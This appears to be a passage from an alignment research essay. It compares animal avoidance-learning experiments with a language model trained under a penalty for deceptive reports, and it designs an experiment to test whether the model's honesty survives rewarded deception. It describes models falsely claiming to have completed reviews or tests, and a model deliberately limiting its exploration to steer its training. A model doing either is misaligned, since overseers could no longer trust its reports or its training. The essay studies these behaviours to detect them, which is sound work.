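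In a 1953 study, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded, to avoid an electric shock. *Avoidance learning*, a review of this research, describes how the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned the shock off for good. A dog that always jumps in time never learns what would happen if it stayed.

Preventing an animal from avoiding a shock forces it to find out whether the shock still comes. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, rats learned to escape a shock by stepping onto a platform when they heard a tone. The researchers then removed the platform and played the tone without the shock for three to five daily sessions, until the rats mostly stopped reacting to it. Finally, they returned the platform. If the rats had been avoiding only because they still expected a shock,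 they should now use the platform less. Adding deceptive rollouts to training similarly exposes the model to the new reward, even if the model would not have sampled deception itself.

A lack of experience does not explain all persistent avoidance. Solomon and colleagues' dogs still jumped after hearing the buzzer many times without a shock, in a treatment meant to reduce their fear. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a strain of rat that avoided less by the end of each session without shocks, but avoided again on the first trial of the next. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* suggests that avoidance can become a habit that no longer depends on fear. Some effect of a deception penalty might likewise remain even after the model has sampled deception in training.

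Forced exploration can also affect the behaviour it is meant to test. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats had 8 or 20 days of avoidance training before a barrier blocked their platform. The rats trained for longer stayed more fearful while the platform was blocked and kept avoiding afterwards. The researchers suggest that losing access to the platform made these rats generally anxious. An experiment on a language model therefore needs a comparison model that gets the same deceptive examples.

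Experiments on punishment are a closer parallel to the deception penalty, because the punished action had previously earned a reward. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reports that the effects of punishment ranged from brief suppression to complete suppression with no observed recovery. Even mild punishment could have lasting effects if the animal had another way to get the reward. In one experiment, animals stopped taking a punished route to food, then learned a new one and never went back. Honest reporting is a similar alternative because it gives the assistant a reward of 1.0. But an animal that never returns to the old route cannot discover that it is safe, so either a lack of sampling or a lasting change in the animal could explain this result.

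### The decisive experiment

The best experiment compares a model that became honest under a deception penalty with one that deceives equally rarely but never had such a penalty. Researchers give both models the same rewarded examples of deception and measure how quickly each becomes deceptive.

Finding a suitable comparison model is the hardest part. The original assistant deceives 5% of the time, but the penalized one might deceive only 0.033% of the time. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the original on its own honest reports until it deceives as rarely as the penalized one, but this could make the copy more honest in general, which would hide an effect of the penalty. They could instead fine-tune the penalized assistant on a few deceptive reports until it deceives 5% of the time, but this could erase the effect before the experiment begins. A result that appears with both methods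 would be much more convincing than one from either alone.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Train both models with the task reward alone. Leave out the KL penalty, because different reference models could pull them in different directions.
2. At each step, replace one honest rollout with a prewritten deceptive report in four of the sixteen groups. Deceptive reports then make up at least 1.6% of all rollouts, and both models get the same ones.
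3. Count deceptive reports among each model's own responses to new prompts, using a check that played no part in training.
4. Train further copies of both models without the inserted reports.
5. Repeat every condition with several random seeds, because chance alone can produce large differences between runs.

The algorithm must treat the inserted reports as if the model had sampled them. If it corrected for their true rarity, it would multiply each report's effect by about 0.02 and largely cancel the intervention.

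In the two-response case, the models would respond identically, because each update depends only on the current probability of deception and the advantages, which are the same for both. With a step size of 0.025, each inserted report raises the log-odds of deception by 0.19. Going from 0.033% to 5% requires a rise of 5.1, which would take about 26 inserted reports, or seven steps. Any difference between real models would have to come from something the starting probability does not capture.

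The penalty might have caused that difference by changing how quickly the model learns in general, as past rewards did in Schulz's games. The researchers should therefore also reward a harmless behaviour that is equally rare in both models, such as ending a report with a particular phrase.

| Return of deception in the penalized model | Learning of the harmless phrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
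| As fast as in the comparison model | Equally fast | A lack of sampling had kept the model honest |
| Slower | Equally fast | The penalty left a specific resistance to deception |
| Slower | Slower | The penalty made the model slower to learn in general |
| Faster | Equally fast | The penalty suppressed deception but left it easy to relearn |

The copies without inserted reports serve as a check on whether a lack of sampling was the obstacle. If the penalized copy becomes deceptive just as quickly without the reports as with them, training was already producing enough deceptive samples on its own.

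A model that resists deception in particular could still resist only one kind of it. If all the inserted reports falsely claim a complete review, the model may resist only that claim. The researchers should also insert other kinds of deception, such as false statements about test results, and measure how far each kind spreads. An honest disposition should slow the spread of even the kinds that the penalty never covered.

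### Would an honest model relapse too?

GRPO reinforces a rewarded deceptive report regardless of why the model was honest before. A model with an honest disposition could therefore become deceptive too, which seems to undermine the experiment.

The objection is right that a relapse alone is not evidence against an honest disposition, so the experiment above relies on the difference in speed. The same advantage can change two models by different amounts because its effect on responses to other prompts depends on each model's parameters.

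Suppose each inserted report raises the log-odds of deception by only 0.05 in the penalized model. That model would then need about 100 inserted reports to reach a deception rate of 5%, while the matched model needs 26. This difference would be good evidence that the penalty had left some resistance. But at four inserted reports per step, the resistance would delay deception by fewer than twenty steps, so it would be too weak to protect the model once training regularly rewards deception.

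Relapse at the ordinary speed would not rule out an honest disposition either, because a disposition might make a model honest across many new situations and yet be as easy to train away as any other behaviour. Tests with new prompts, higher stakes and forced openings avoid this difficulty because they leave the parameters unchanged. An assistant that passed them but relapsed at that speed would have an honest disposition that further training could easily remove.

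### Could an honest disposition work by not sampling deception?

In most situations, lying does not occur to honest people. An honest disposition in a language model might likewise consist of giving deceptive responses a very low probability. If so, a lack of sampling would be how the disposition works, and the two explanations would not compete.

Outside its written reasoning, a language model has no general mechanism for sampling a lie and then discarding it, so an honest disposition has to appear as a low probability of deception. The absence of deceptive rollouts is therefore not in itself evidence against honesty. But this does not show that every low probability of deception reflects an honest disposition. Suppose two assistants each deceive 0.033% of the time on the training prompts. Under pressure on unfamiliar tasks, one deceives 0.05% of the time and the other 12%. Only the first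 has a tendency to honesty that extends beyond the situations it trained on.

Exploration collapse could still explain why both assistants stayed honest during training. It explains why their behavior didn't change after the penalty was removed, while an honest disposition concerns how widely a model's honesty extends. The first assistant could have a real disposition that lasted only because training never sampled enough deception to weaken it. A model could also cause the lack of sampling deliberately, by limiting its exploration to influence its training, as *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

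A model's written reasoning could show whether it considers deception and rejects it or never considers it. A model that writes "I could claim to have read every file, but that would be false" has sampled the idea of deceiving without sampling the deceptive report. But the absence of such passages is weak evidence that the model never considers deceiving, because training can suppress them, as it probably did in Google's run.
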